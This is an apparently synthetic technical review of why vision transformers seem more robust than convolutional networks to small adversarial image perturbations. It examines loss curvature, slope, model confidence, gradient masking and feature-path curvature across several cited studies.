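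Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether low curvature causes robustness or only accompanies it by training networks with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. Under a 20-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to eight grey levels, their ResNet-18 reached 36.3% accuracy, compared with 43.7% after adversarial training and zero after ordinary training. The penalty reduced accuracy on clean images from 94.9% to 81.2%. They concluded that adversarial training makes a network robust mainly by reducing curvature.

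Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, later applied the same penalty to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and found that it also more than halved the slope, from 19.7 to 8.9. The penalty does make networks more robust, but because the slope fell too, the experiment does not isolate curvature as the reason.

Curvature can also make a model look more robust than it is. Qin and colleagues adversarially trained a wide ResNet using attacks of different strengths. When the training attack took only one or two steps, γ was around 10, and a strong attack reduced the network's accuracy to zero. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and the network kept about 46% accuracy. Training on weak attacks had produced a jagged loss on which short gradient searches fail, a form of gradient masking that a nearly linear loss avoids. Moosavi-Dezfooli and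 colleagues saw the same effect. Before the extra training, their network had 38.0% accuracy under the one-step attack but only 0.2% under PGD. Afterwards, the two attacks were almost equally effective.

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, found that adversarially trained ResNets were most robust with moderately curved activation functions, so less curvature in one part of a network does not always make the network more robust.

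### Smooth but steep, shallow but curved

A loss surface with no curvature can still be easy to attack. Suppose one model's loss rises along the attack direction by 2t, where t is the distance in grey levels, and another's rises by 4t². The first model's loss has no curvature, but at a quarter of a grey level it has risen by 0.5 and the second's by only 0.25. The rises are equal at half a grey level, and at one full level they are 2 and 4. The model with no curvature is therefore safer only if the attack radius is more than half a grey level.

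Srinivas and colleagues provide measurements of real networks that show the same separation. To compare shapes, they divided the size of the Hessian by the size of the gradient:

C(x) = ‖H‖ / (‖g‖ + a small constant)

Multiplying the whole loss by ten makes the surface steeper but hardly changes this normalised curvature, because the surface's relative departure from a straight line stays the same. They trained one ResNet-18 with components and penalties that reduce curvature, one with a penalty on slope, and one with both. All three had a clean accuracy of about 77% on CIFAR-100. The last two columns of the table give accuracy under PGD with perturbations of Euclidean length at most 0.1 or 0.2.

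| Training | Slope | Normalised curvature | Accuracy at 0.1 (%) | Accuracy at 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6 | 16.1 |
| Curvature reduced | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7 | 17.7 |
| Slope reduced | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1 | 38.1 |
| Both reduced | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4 | 42.7 |

Cutting curvature to about a quarter, with a slightly higher slope, raised accuracy by only two points at a radius of 0.1. The slope-penalised network was more curved than the low-curvature one, but its accuracy was 21 points higher. When the slope was already low, reducing curvature added 2.3 points at a radius of 0.1 and 4.6 points at 0.2, which is consistent with curvature mattering more as the radius grows.

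These results cover only small images and convolutional networks, attacked with PGD alone. But if large transformers behave similarly, low curvature alone would explain little of an advantage that exists only at tiny radii. The ViT would also need a lower slope relative to the rise in loss needed to change its answer.

### The loss during an attack

Paul and Chen measured how the loss on their 100 images grew during an attack. They did not measure its slope or curvature. They compared ViT-L/16, with 305 million weights, and BiT-m r101x3, with 388 million. Both were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, and their published clean accuracies are 85.2% and 84.7%. But in Paul and Chen's image-masking test, the models scored 83% and 79% on 1,000 unmasked images, so they may have been less evenly matched than the published figures suggest.

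Paul and Chen attacked the models with PGD, but used the Adam optimiser to set the steps instead of moving each pixel value by the usual fixed amount. They kept the attack within a radius of about a quarter of a grey level. Their finding that the ViT's loss rises more slowly comes from a plot of the mean and standard deviation of the cross-entropy loss against the number of steps. They also plotted five images separately, which they say they did not pick for effect. They report only these curves, with no table of slopes or final losses.

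The horizontal axis makes the curves hard to interpret. Adam's steps are typically about as large as its learning rate, which here was half the radius. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, most pixel values reach their limit after two or three steps. Most of the curve would then show how quickly the attack finds better perturbations at a nearly fixed distance from the image. A slow rise could mean that the ViT's loss is shallow everywhere within the radius, or that Adam has more difficulty searching it. Plotting the loss against distance would have come closer to measuring the shape of the loss surface.

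Paul and Chen also found that the perturbations looked smoother for the ViT. This smoothness is in the pattern added to the picture, not in how the loss responds, and is more relevant to which features the ViT uses.

Shao and colleagues plotted similar curves for ViT-S/16 and a ResNet-18, at the much larger radii of 0.01 and 0.03 (about 2.6 and 7.7 grey levels). They wanted to rule out that ViTs only seemed robust because the attack had stopped too early. The ViT's loss levelled off at a much lower value than the ResNet's, so they concluded that stopping too early was not the cause.

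The curves cannot explain accuracy under attack at these radii, because both models lose almost all of it. In the same study, 40-step PGD at 0.01 left the ViT with 1.0% accuracy and the ResNet with 0.1%. The remaining difference in loss mostly reflects how little probability each model assigned to the correct class, which does not matter to an attacker who only needs a misclassification.

A level loss curve does not prove that the attack has found the worst perturbation, because more steps of the same kind also stop helping when misleading gradients keep the attack from finding it. Shao and colleagues' other results show that PGD did miss many adversarial examples. At a radius of 0.003, ViT-S/16 had 24.6% accuracy under PGD but only 6.0% under AutoAttack. The ResNet-18 fell from 2.0% to 0.4%, so the ViT's lead shrank from 22.6 points to 5.6. The AutoAttack results are therefore better evidence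 than the loss curves that the ViT is more robust, but they also show that PGD exaggerated its advantage at this radius.

### What randomised smoothing measures

Shao and colleagues' certified results might seem better evidence for smoothness, since they involve no attack. At a Euclidean distance of 0.5, the guarantee covered 39.7% of images for ViT-S/16, 34.8% for ConvNeXt-S and 26.8% for ResNet50.

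Randomised smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of an image. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the guaranteed distance is

R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers under noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Shao and colleagues used σ = 0.25. If only two answers occur, the model must give the most common one on about 66% of noisy copies for a guarantee at distance 0.1, and on about 98% for a guarantee at distance 0.5. Certified accuracy at 0.5 is therefore the share of images on which the model almost always gives the right answer despite random noise.

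That is very different from the slope of the loss at the clean image. Noise of this strength moves a 224-by-224 colour image by a Euclidean distance of about 97, nearly 200 times the distance the guarantee covers. Averaging over such a wide neighbourhood also smooths out sharp changes in any classifier, so the guarantee applies to the averaged system and not to the network inside it.

The smoothed ResNet50 is probably more robust than an unsmoothed ResNet mainly because of the denoising and averaging around it. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by at most 0.001 has a Euclidean length of at most 0.39, so a guarantee at radius 0.4 covers all such perturbations. With smoothing, that guarantee holds for 44.2% of images with ViT-S/16 and 31.4% with ResNet50. Without smoothing, the ResNet50-32x4d in Shao and colleagues' attack tests had only 13.2% accuracy when pixel values could change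 by up to 0.001.

The denoiser may also account for much of the difference between architectures. Without one, ViT-S/16 classified 5.0% of the noisy images correctly and the ResNets about 6.0%, so the ViT tolerated the raw noise no better. The ViT did better only after Shao and colleagues had trained a denoiser for each classifier, which they found harder to do for the ResNet. Part of the certified gap could therefore come from how well each denoiser was trained.

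The certified ranking also differs from the ranking under attack. DeiT-S/16 was certified at a radius of 0.5 on 44.8% of images, more than ViT-S/16, but it did much worse than ViT-S/16 under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001. We would not expect this reversal if both tests measured the smoothness of the same loss surface. The certified results are good evidence that a ViT works well behind a denoiser, but only weak evidence that its input loss surface is smoother.

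### How confidence changes the curve

Even if both attacks were perfect, the loss curves would still be an unreliable measure of robustness, because cross-entropy loss depends on a model's confidence as well as its decision. Two models can make the same decisions on every possible image, and so be equally robust, while their losses rise by very different amounts.

This is easiest to see with two classes. A network produces a score for each class, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Let the margin m be the logit of the right class minus the logit of the wrong one. The model is right when m is positive, and its loss is

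L = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

If an attack pushes the margin from 4 to −1, the loss rises from 0.02 to 1.31. Doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles all the logits, so the same attack moves the margin from 8 to −2 and the loss from 0.0003 to 2.13. The doubling changes neither the model's decision on any image nor the smallest perturbation that fools it. The table also includes a version with halved logits. The table's last column gives the slope of the loss at the clean image, per unit of the original margin.

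| Logits | Margin before and after | Loss before | Loss after | Slope at the clean image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 2 to −0.5 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.060 |
| Original | 4 to −1 | 0.02 | 1.31 | 0.018 |
| Doubled | 8 to −2 | 0.0003 | 2.13 | 0.0007 |

All three models are equally robust, but the two measures of smoothness give contradictory results. The model with halved logits is the smoothest as measured by how far the loss rises under attack. The slope at the clean image is by far the smallest for the model with doubled logits, because its loss starts out almost flat.

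Paul and Chen used only images that both models classified correctly, but this does not remove the problem. Both margins start above zero, yet one model could still be much more confident than the other. If the ViT tends to be less confident, its loss will rise less when an attack succeeds, even if fooling it takes no larger a perturbation. We can't tell how large this effect was in their experiment, because they did not report the models' confidence or how many of the 100 images the attack caused each model to misclassify.

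The scale of the logits cannot explain away the AutoAttack results in the same way, because robust accuracy depends only on which class the model picks. The ViTs' advantage at small radii can be real even if the loss curves are poor evidence about its cause. The curves also partly measure the same thing as robust accuracy. With two classes, a model is wrong exactly when its loss exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes the correspondence is looser, but a model whose loss stays below 0.69 throughout an attack must still be classifying the image correctly.

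Confidence also affects the measured curvature. Even if the margin changed in a perfectly straight line with the image, cross-entropy would bend, because its slope depends on the margin. Qin and colleagues derived a related connection. If p is the probability that the model gives the right class, then for any perturbation within the radius

|gᵀδ| ≤ √((2 / p) · (γ(ε, x) + e))

where e is the size of the error in a quadratic approximation of the loss. When that error is small, a confident model whose loss is nearly linear cannot also have a steep loss. Slope, curvature and confidence are therefore not three independent causes that a single loss curve could tell apart.

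### Slopes measured directly

A lower slope at the clean image would be more informative than a loss curve, although the model's confidence also affects the slope. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the average L1 norm of the input gradient for several ordinarily trained models on 10,000 ImageNet images. The
average for the convolutional ResNet-50 was 3,013, which fell between those of two transformers, Swin-L (2,408) and Swin-B (3,892).

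Swin is not a plain ViT, so these figures do not directly test Paul and Chen's claim, but they do show that average slope predicts robustness poorly across designs. Swin-L had the lowest slope of the three, yet in Shao and colleagues' test it kept only 4.3% accuracy at a radius of 0.001, less than ResNet50-32x4d. The slope and accuracy measurements may have used different checkpoints, and a few very steep images can dominate an average. For an ordinarily trained Swin, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found an average Euclidean gradient length of 28.7, with a standard deviation of 93.8.

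A low slope can be misleading on individual images. Ten-step PGD at four grey levels failed on only 0.25% of the images for the ResNet-50. The gradient's L1 norm averaged 0.03 on those images and 3,021 on the images where PGD succeeded. The loss seemed very flat around those it failed on, but AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero. PGD probably failed because the model was so confident that the cross-entropy loss had almost no gradient to follow, as in the row with doubled logits. Qin and colleagues attacked the difference between logits instead of cross-entropy because they found that this lowered accuracy further.

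Reducing the slope can still make either kind of network more robust. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin model with a penalty on the slope at clean images, its accuracy under AutoAttack at four grey levels rose from zero to 51.6%, close to the 56.1% from adversarial training. With the same penalty, a ResNet-50 reached 30.0% if it used GELU but only 6.8% if it used ReLU. It remains to be shown that ordinary training gives plain ViTs a lower slope than comparable convolutional networks, and that this lower slope accounts for the ViTs' advantage.

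*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) compares how much the average gradient length varies from one batch of CIFAR-10 images to the next. The standard deviation divided by the mean was 0.345 for ViT-B/16, 0.247 for ResNet-18 and 0.268 for DenseNet-121, another convolutional network. The paper interprets this as noisier local gradients in the ViT. But a model whose gradients are all tiny can still have a high ratio, because dividing by the mean removes their overall size. Since the ratio only measures variation between batches, it neither supports nor contradicts the claim that a ViT's loss is shallower or less curved around a given image.

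### What a better test would hold fixed

The most important change would be to measure the margin instead of the loss. With many classes, the margin M is the logit of the right class minus the highest other logit. An attack succeeds when M falls below zero, so success depends on how far M falls relative to its starting value. In the two-class example, the attack removes 125% of the margin in all three versions of the model.

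To avoid restating robustness, the test should also split this fall into parts. The straight-line prediction is that an attack at radius ε removes a fraction

ε‖∇M(x)‖₁ / M(x)

of the margin, where ∇M is the gradient of the margin with respect to the image. Doubling the logits doubles the top and the bottom and leaves the fraction alone. A local linearity error for the margin, again divided by M(x), would then show how much the surface's bending can add. If ViTs have an advantage in the straight-line part, their surfaces are shallower relative to the margin. If it lies in the remainder, they are less curved.

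Srinivas and colleagues' normalised curvature would also be useful here, but only when applied to the margin. When applied to cross-entropy, it still depends on confidence. In the two-class example with a straight-line margin, doubling the logits roughly doubles the normalised curvature at the clean image.

Curvature has to be measured over a finite distance. The logits of a ReLU network with otherwise linear layers are piecewise linear in the input, so their second derivative is zero almost everywhere. By that measure, the network would seem perfectly linear beside a transformer with GELU, however sharply its slope changes between pieces. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues dealt with this by comparing gradients at two points a small distance apart, which captures the changes in slope between them.

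Measuring the loss surface only at the clean image is not enough either. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' slope-penalised and adversarially trained Swin models had the same average slope at clean images (0.31 in Euclidean length) and almost the same normalised curvature (2.15 and 2.17), yet the adversarially trained model was about 4.5 points more robust. Along the line from each clean image to its attacked version, the slope-penalised model's curvature rose sharply soon after leaving the clean image, and its loss ended up higher than the adversarially trained model's.

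The rest of the comparison should be as even as possible, with the same images, similar clean accuracy, the same training recipe, and measurements at equal distances instead of equal numbers of attack steps. Paul and Chen's experiment met the first of these conditions and perhaps the second. Their result could mean that the ViT's loss surface is smoother, that the ViT is less confident, or that Adam searches it less efficiently. Lower confidence is a plausible explanation because *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022) links how transformers respond to small input changes to both high robustness and underconfident predictions.

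## Is a transformer's response to small input changes less curved?

A loss reduces a network's response to one number, which depends on the network's confidence. *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers*, by Juyeop Kim and three colleagues, avoids this problem by tracking the network's features, the vector of numbers that the final layer turns into class scores. Kim and colleagues found that as an image changes, a transformer's features move along more curved paths than a convolutional network's, whereas a smoother response should produce straighter paths. They argue that this curvature makes transformers hard to attack.

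### Paths that bend

Kim and colleagues computed the fast gradient sign direction once, at the clean image, and then moved the image along it in 50 equal steps without changing course. Each step changed every pixel value by 0.001 of the pixel range, about a quarter of a grey level, so the whole journey covered about 13 grey levels. If dₙ is the movement of the features during step n, the turn between that step and the next is

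θₙ = arccos( dₙ · dₙ₊₁ / (‖dₙ‖ ‖dₙ₊₁‖) )

A path that never turns has an angle of zero throughout, whatever the lengths of its steps.

On ImageNet validation images, the features of ResNet50 and of MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, moved in an almost straight line. Those of ViT-B/16 and Swin-T turned sharply in the first few steps for some images and then straightened out, more slowly in ViT-B/16 than in Swin-T. The angle between the first movement and the total movement so far grew and then settled, which shows that the path curved rather than zigzagged. The transformers' features still turned when Kim and colleagues tried 1,000 gradient directions, one for each ImageNet class, on each of ten images, so the turning did not depend on one choice of direction.

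The transformers' images fell into two groups according to the size of the first turn, θ₁. When θ₁ was large, the features had to move much farther before the model's answer changed than when it was small. Kim and colleagues then attacked every correctly classified image with ten gradient-sign steps, at radii of 0.001 and 0.002. The images with a large θ₁ stayed correctly classified most often, and they account for much of the transformers' lead in average accuracy.

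### Robustness from curvature instead of smoothness

A bend in the path of the features could protect an image. Suppose that each step moves the features by one unit and that a class boundary lies ten units straight ahead. Ten steps in a straight line reach it. If the path instead turns by 18 degrees at every step, always the same way, the features end up only one unit closer to the boundary after ten steps, because the rest of the movement goes sideways or cancels out.

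This reverses Paul and Chen's explanation, in which the loss rises slowly because the surface is smooth. A bent path also makes the loss rise slowly, so a slowly rising loss curve fits both explanations. The gradient at the clean image can distinguish them, because it stays accurate for some distance on a smooth surface but soon points the wrong way on a bent path.

Curvature can help either the attacker or the defender, depending on what bends and in which direction. In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' bound, more upward bending of the loss brings adversarial examples closer, which helps an attacker who can find the direction where the bending is greatest. Kim and colleagues measured how the features bend along a direction the attacker has already chosen, and this curvature can help the defender. A surface can have both kinds of curvature, and then a good search for adversarial examples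 will succeed where a crude one fails.

The evidence that bends cause robustness is also only a correlation across images. Kim and colleagues did not straighten a trained transformer's response and check whether the model became easier to attack. Images with large first turns may differ from the others in ways that would protect them even without the bends.

### Why underconfidence seemed to be a paradox

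Kim and colleagues began with a puzzle about confidence. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right on 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence. To see which way a model errs, they sorted its predictions into bins by confidence and computed a signed calibration error,

Σᵢ Pᵢ (accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ)

where Pᵢ is the share of images in bin i. A positive result means that the model is right more often than its confidence suggests. ResNet50 and MobileNetV2 had negative errors, so they were overconfident, while ViT-B/16 and Swin-T had positive ones and were underconfident.

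The transformers' images had to move farther along the gradient-sign direction before the answer changed, even though the models were underconfident. Low confidence usually suggests that an image lies near a class boundary, which should make the model easy to fool. Kim and colleagues argue that a boundary is indeed nearby, but the bent path misses it.

To test this, Kim and colleagues first added random noise to an image, then computed a new gradient-sign direction from the noisy image and moved along it. The features now followed an almost straight path. For most images, Swin-T's prediction changed after a much shorter distance than when starting from the clean image. They conclude that the noise had moved the image out of a small curved region, and that the decision boundary had been nearby all along.

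That conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows. The random jump was 0.05 of the pixel range for Swin-T and 0.20 for ViT-B/16, or about 13 and 51 grey levels, while the attacks that failed on the curved images had radii of 0.001 and 0.002. The test therefore shows that a boundary lies close to a noisy image, but that image is 25 to 200 times farther from the original than the attack could reach. Noise that strong could itself have pushed the image towards a boundary. Showing that an adversarial example exists within the attack radius requires finding one there.

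The puzzle may also have a simpler explanation. Halving all the logits makes a model less confident without moving any decision boundary, so a model can be both underconfident and robust for reasons unrelated to curvature. Training recipes can also lower confidence. Kim and colleagues used PyTorch weights for the two transformers that were trained with label smoothing, which sets the target for the right class below 100%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Both encourage less extreme probabilities, and the older recipe behind their ResNet50 uses neither.

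Their additional results fit this alternative, because the presence of attention does not explain which models were underconfident. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network with a modern training recipe, was underconfident like the transformers. DeiT-Ti, a very small DeiT, was also underconfident, but the version distilled from a convolutional network was overconfident.

### Is the boundary far away or only hard to find?

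If Kim and colleagues are right that a decision boundary lies close to the images where the model's response is curved, then the transformers' apparent robustness is partly due to gradient masking. A very confident model can hide its weaknesses by leaving an attack almost no gradient to follow. A curved response would hide them because the gradient, though large, is accurate only over a tiny distance, so each step of the attack is misdirected.

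PGD recalculates the gradient at every step, so it can follow a gentle bend, but it may still fail on a sharp one. AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, searches more effectively. If bends are only hiding nearby boundaries, accuracy should fall a long way when AutoAttack replaces PGD, but it should barely fall if the nearest boundary is outside the radius. Shao and colleagues ran both attacks at a radius of 0.001. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack as a share of accuracy under PGD.

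| Model | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained with SAM | 63.4 | 59.8 | 94 |
| ViT-S/16 | 55.4 | 48.1 | 87 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 41.9 | 34.5 | 82 |
| DeiT-Ti, distilled | 40.6 | 31.1 | 77 |
| DeiT-Ti | 36.8 | 23.4 | 64 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 48.9 | 30.2 | 62 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 28.2 | 13.2 | 47 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 46.6 | 20.4 | 44 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 42.4 | 15.9 | 38 |
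| Swin-T | 33.5 | 6.8 | 20 |
| Swin-S | 40.0 | 7.9 | 20 |

At this radius, ViT-S/16 leads ResNet50-32x4d by 27 points under PGD and by 35 under the stronger AutoAttack, so masking cannot be the main reason for its lead. At 0.003, however, ViT-S/16 keeps only about a quarter of its PGD accuracy, so the result does not hold even for slightly larger perturbations.

Swin-S, by contrast, scores 12 points above the ResNet under PGD but 5 points below it under AutoAttack. ConvNeXt-S's lead over the ResNet shrinks from 14 points under PGD to less than 3 under AutoAttack. (Shao and colleagues' frequency study lists 15.9% for ConvNeXt-S under PGD as well, but that row matches the model's AutoAttack results at every radius the two have in common, so it is probably a copying error.) A researcher who used only PGD would have concluded that Swin and ConvNeXt share the ViT's advantage.

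Kim and colleagues demonstrated the effect of the random jump on Swin-T, which loses about four-fifths of its apparent robustness under AutoAttack. They seem to be right that this model's boundaries are close and hard to find, but if so, curvature has not made it robust in any useful sense. ConvNeXt-Tiny also behaved like the transformers in their tests, with the same kind of turning and long paths to the boundary, but the larger ConvNeXt-S is almost as easy to fool as a ResNet.

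Kim and colleagues found that the distilled DeiT-Ti behaved like a convolutional network, with straighter paths and a shorter distance to the boundary, and they describe it as less robust than the plain version. In Shao and colleagues' tests, however, the distilled model, which has the straighter response, was more robust than the plain one by 4 points under PGD and 8 under AutoAttack. It also kept a larger share of its accuracy.

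Masking may also explain a good part of the robustness that Kim and colleagues observed in the plain ViT-B/16. DeiT-B/16 and the original ViT-B/16 share the same design, but DeiT-B/16 keeps 44% of its PGD accuracy and the original keeps 81%. The ViT-B/16 that Kim and colleagues studied is probably closer to DeiT-B/16, because PyTorch trained it on ImageNet alone with a recipe adapted from DeiT's.

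A drop in accuracy from PGD to AutoAttack does not by itself prove gradient masking. ResNet50-32x4d loses more than half its accuracy even though its features hardly change direction, perhaps because PGD's fixed step size or cross-entropy loss works poorly on that model. Shao and colleagues report only the combined result of AutoAttack's four attacks. Separate results would show how often the gradient-free attack succeeded after the others had failed. Frequent success would be much stronger evidence of misleading gradients.

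### How far a linear prediction holds

Kim and colleagues compared each movement of the features only with the next one. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, compared such movements with what the gradient at the clean image predicts.

Let Φ(x) be the features for image x, and let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel value. If the image moves by a distance η in direction u, the linear prediction is that the features move by ηJu, while the actual movement is

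Δ = Φ(x + ηu) − Φ(x)

Szymkowiak and colleagues compare the two in length and in direction:

r = average of ‖Δ‖² / average of ‖ηJu‖²

c = average cosine of the angle between Δ and Ju

Both measures start at 1 for very small changes. The *departure scale* is the smallest η at which either measure leaves a chosen tolerance. At a tolerance of 10%, this means r falls below 0.9 or rises above 1.11, or c falls below 0.9 (an angle of about 26 degrees). The departure scale is given in grey levels, as the root-mean-square change per pixel value.

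The measurements covered 1,000 ImageNet validation images, with 2,048 random directions for each. The median departure scale was 0.15 grey levels for ResNet-50, 0.12 for ConvNeXt-T and 0.16 for ViT-S/16. These differences are small compared with the variation between images. The middle half of the images ranged from 0.09 to 0.26 for the ViT and from 0.08 to 0.23 for the ResNet. By this measure, a transformer's response is about as curved as a convolutional network's.

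Training makes more difference than architecture. A ViT-S/16 trained with DeiT's recipe had a median linear range of 0.23, and so did a ResNet-50 from another source. Two ViTs trained in other ways had the longest and shortest linear ranges of all the models. The range was 0.31 for DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, and 0.05 for CLIP, which learned to match images with captions.

With random weights, the median departure scale was 0.26 grey levels for ResNet-50, 6.9 for ViT-S/16 and 13.2 for ConvNeXt-T. The ViT design therefore starts with a much longer linear range than a ResNet, but so does ConvNeXt, which has no attention, and training removes the difference in both. When Szymkowiak and colleagues followed a ConvNeXt-T through 128 epochs, its departure scale fell from 16.2 grey levels to 1.4 within the first epoch and ended at 0.17. Anyone who attributes smoothness to the architecture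 alone would have to explain why training removes it.

The linear range is also short for changes to coarse patterns. When Szymkowiak and colleagues restricted the random directions to particular bands of spatial frequency, the median linear range always stayed between 0.07 and 0.40 grey levels. In the lowest-frequency band, it was about twice as long as with unrestricted directions for ResNet-50 and about three times as long for ConvNeXt-T, but almost unchanged for ViT-S/16.

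In the ViT and ConvNeXt, the features moved much farther than predicted only in the last layers. Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, found a similar pattern in a ViT-B under attack. Small input changes had little effect in the early layers and a large effect in the last few.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

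Kim and colleagues found sharp turns in transformers and almost none in a ResNet, but Szymkowiak and colleagues found that all three designs stop responding linearly at about the same point. The studies differ in step size, range and, most importantly, the direction of the input changes.

Kim and colleagues' first step was 0.255 grey levels long, more than the median departure scale of all three trained networks. Their first angle, θ₁, compares the movement between 0 and 0.255 grey levels with the movement between 0.255 and 0.51, by which point the linear prediction has failed for most images along random directions. Their 50 steps extend to about 13 grey levels. An almost straight path over that range shows that successive movements have similar directions, but not whether any of them matches the movement predicted by the Jacobian at the clean image.

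The angle used by Szymkowiak and colleagues also doesn't measure how far the features move. If features keep moving in the same direction but by less and less, their path is straight even though the response is highly nonlinear. Their data contain a clear example of this when they test directions that aren't random.

Random directions matter little to an attacker. The Jacobian's leading singular direction is the one in which it predicts the strongest response to a change of a given size. In the networks that Szymkowiak and colleagues tested, that predicted response was about 130 to 220 times as large as the response to a random change. The gradient of any loss computed from the features combines the singular directions, giving more weight to the sensitive ones, so attacks follow directions that align more closely with the sensitive ones than random directions do.

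The next table compares the two kinds of direction. All entries are medians in grey levels. The middle columns give the scale at which c falls below 0.5, a turn of 60 degrees from the prediction.

| Network | 10% departure, random | 60° turn, random | 60° turn, most sensitive | 10% departure, random, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 2.49 | 0.26 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.12 | 0.62 | 5.14 | 13.2 |
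| ViT-S/16 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.014 | 6.9 |

Along random directions, the ViT's and the ResNet's features change direction at almost the same size of input change. Along the most sensitive direction, the ViT's features do so at an input change about 180 times smaller than the ResNet's. The ResNet's features keep roughly to their predicted direction for more than two grey levels, but they soon move less far than predicted, and r leaves its 10% tolerance at about 0.007 grey levels, close to the smallest scale measured. Kim and colleagues' angle would miss this nonlinearity because the features still move in a roughly straight line.

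Most of the conflict comes from comparing different directions. Kim and colleagues followed gradient directions, along which a ViT's response turns early and a ResNet's does not. Szymkowiak and colleagues' main figures come from random directions, along which the two models hardly differ. But the ViT's response doesn't turn early along all of its sensitive directions. Along the sixteenth most sensitive one, the ViT's and ResNet's responses both turn by 60 degrees at about 1.27 grey levels.

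The two studies conflict on ConvNeXt-Tiny, although both used PyTorch's weights. Kim and colleagues found that its response turned like a transformer's, whereas Szymkowiak and colleagues found that it had the straightest response of the three models along its most sensitive direction. Kim and colleagues followed the sign of the gradient, which gives every pixel the same weight, while Szymkowiak and colleagues followed a singular direction, and this may explain the difference. Measuring both quantities along the same path, starting well below 0.1 grey levels, would settle the matter.

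Kim and colleagues' breakdown suggests that attention is only one source of the turning. They measured how much each kind of layer added to the first turn, using steps ten times as large as before. In Swin-T, GELU activations added about 43 degrees on average, self-attention about 40, and layer normalisation, which rescales each token's features, about 22. In ResNet50, ReLU added about 19 degrees, while convolution and batch normalisation, both linear in a trained network, added nothing. ConvNeXt uses GELU and layer normalisation, so it could turn sharply without attention.

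### What short linear ranges mean for attacks

Paul and Chen's explanation depends on the loss being smooth at the radii where transformers have an advantage, around a quarter of a grey level. In Szymkowiak and colleagues' measurements, the gradient is already an imprecise guide at that distance. Along random directions its error is moderate there, reaching 50% only at 0.82 grey levels in ResNet-50 and 0.70 in ViT-S/16. Along the most sensitive direction, the error passes 50% before 0.1 grey levels in all three networks. Even if transformers have a lower slope at the clean image, predicting their robustness at that radius therefore also requires information about curvature.

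Gradients that soon become inaccurate as the input changes hinder attacks on ResNets too, so they are not a defence specific to transformers. The DeepFool attack treats the classifier as linear, steps to the nearest predicted class boundary, and repeats. If the linear prediction were exact, one step would always change the answer. Szymkowiak and colleagues ran DeepFool on two ResNets, a ConvNeXt and a ViT, and the first step changed the answer in only 8.5% to 39.4% of images, depending on the model. The median length of that step was 0.06 to 0.13 grey levels, and the median departure scale along it was at most 0.04. The attack needed more steps for images with shorter linear ranges relative to the first step.

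Adversarial training shows that robustness has little to do with a long linear range. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured a series of ResNet-50s trained against attacks of increasing Euclidean length. Over the series, the networks became much less sensitive to small changes. The mean squared length of the predicted response to a random change fell by a factor of about 1,700, or about 41 in length. But the networks did not become linear over a longer distance. The median departure scale stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 grey levels, although the strongest training attacks reached about 3.3.

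This result is compatible with the finding by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that adversarial training greatly reduces curvature. The departure scale compares curvature with slope, so if the slope falls 41-fold and the departure scale does not change, the curvature must have fallen by roughly as much. Together, the results suggest that adversarial training flattens the whole response instead of straightening it. The factor of 1,700 does not measure robustness, because shrinking all the features would also reduce it without changing any of the model's answers.

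Training against attacks that change each pixel value by at most four grey levels gave a somewhat different result. The median departure scale more than tripled for both ViT-S/16 (0.23 to 0.77) and ConvNeXt-T (0.13 to 0.42), while ResNet-50's rose only from 0.23 to 0.38. The transformer's scale increased most in absolute terms, giving it the longest linear range. Still, 0.77 is less than a fifth of the four grey levels that the training was meant to protect against. Training a ResNet-50 at eight grey levels shortened its range to 0.09.

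### Two other kinds of curvature

In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) measure the same angle as Kim and colleagues, but for video. They record a network's features for successive frames and measure how much the path of these features turns from one frame to the next. The idea comes from research on human vision, which found that natural videos follow straighter paths in people's perception than in raw pixels.

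A standard ViT-B/16 and ordinary ResNets made the paths more curved than they were in the pixels. After adversarial training, most image classifiers of either kind made them straighter. This curvature is measured over large input changes, so the results don't establish a link between robustness and a straighter response to small ones. Between two frames, objects move and edges shift, which changes many pixels by far more than a grey level. A network's response could follow a straight path across frames and still bend sharply within a quarter of a grey level of each frame, or the reverse. Even across video frames, robustness doesn't always come with straighter paths. Harrington and colleagues tested a network whose first stage imitates the visual cortex. Earlier work had found this design harder to attack than a standard convolutional network, but its later layers made videos more curved.

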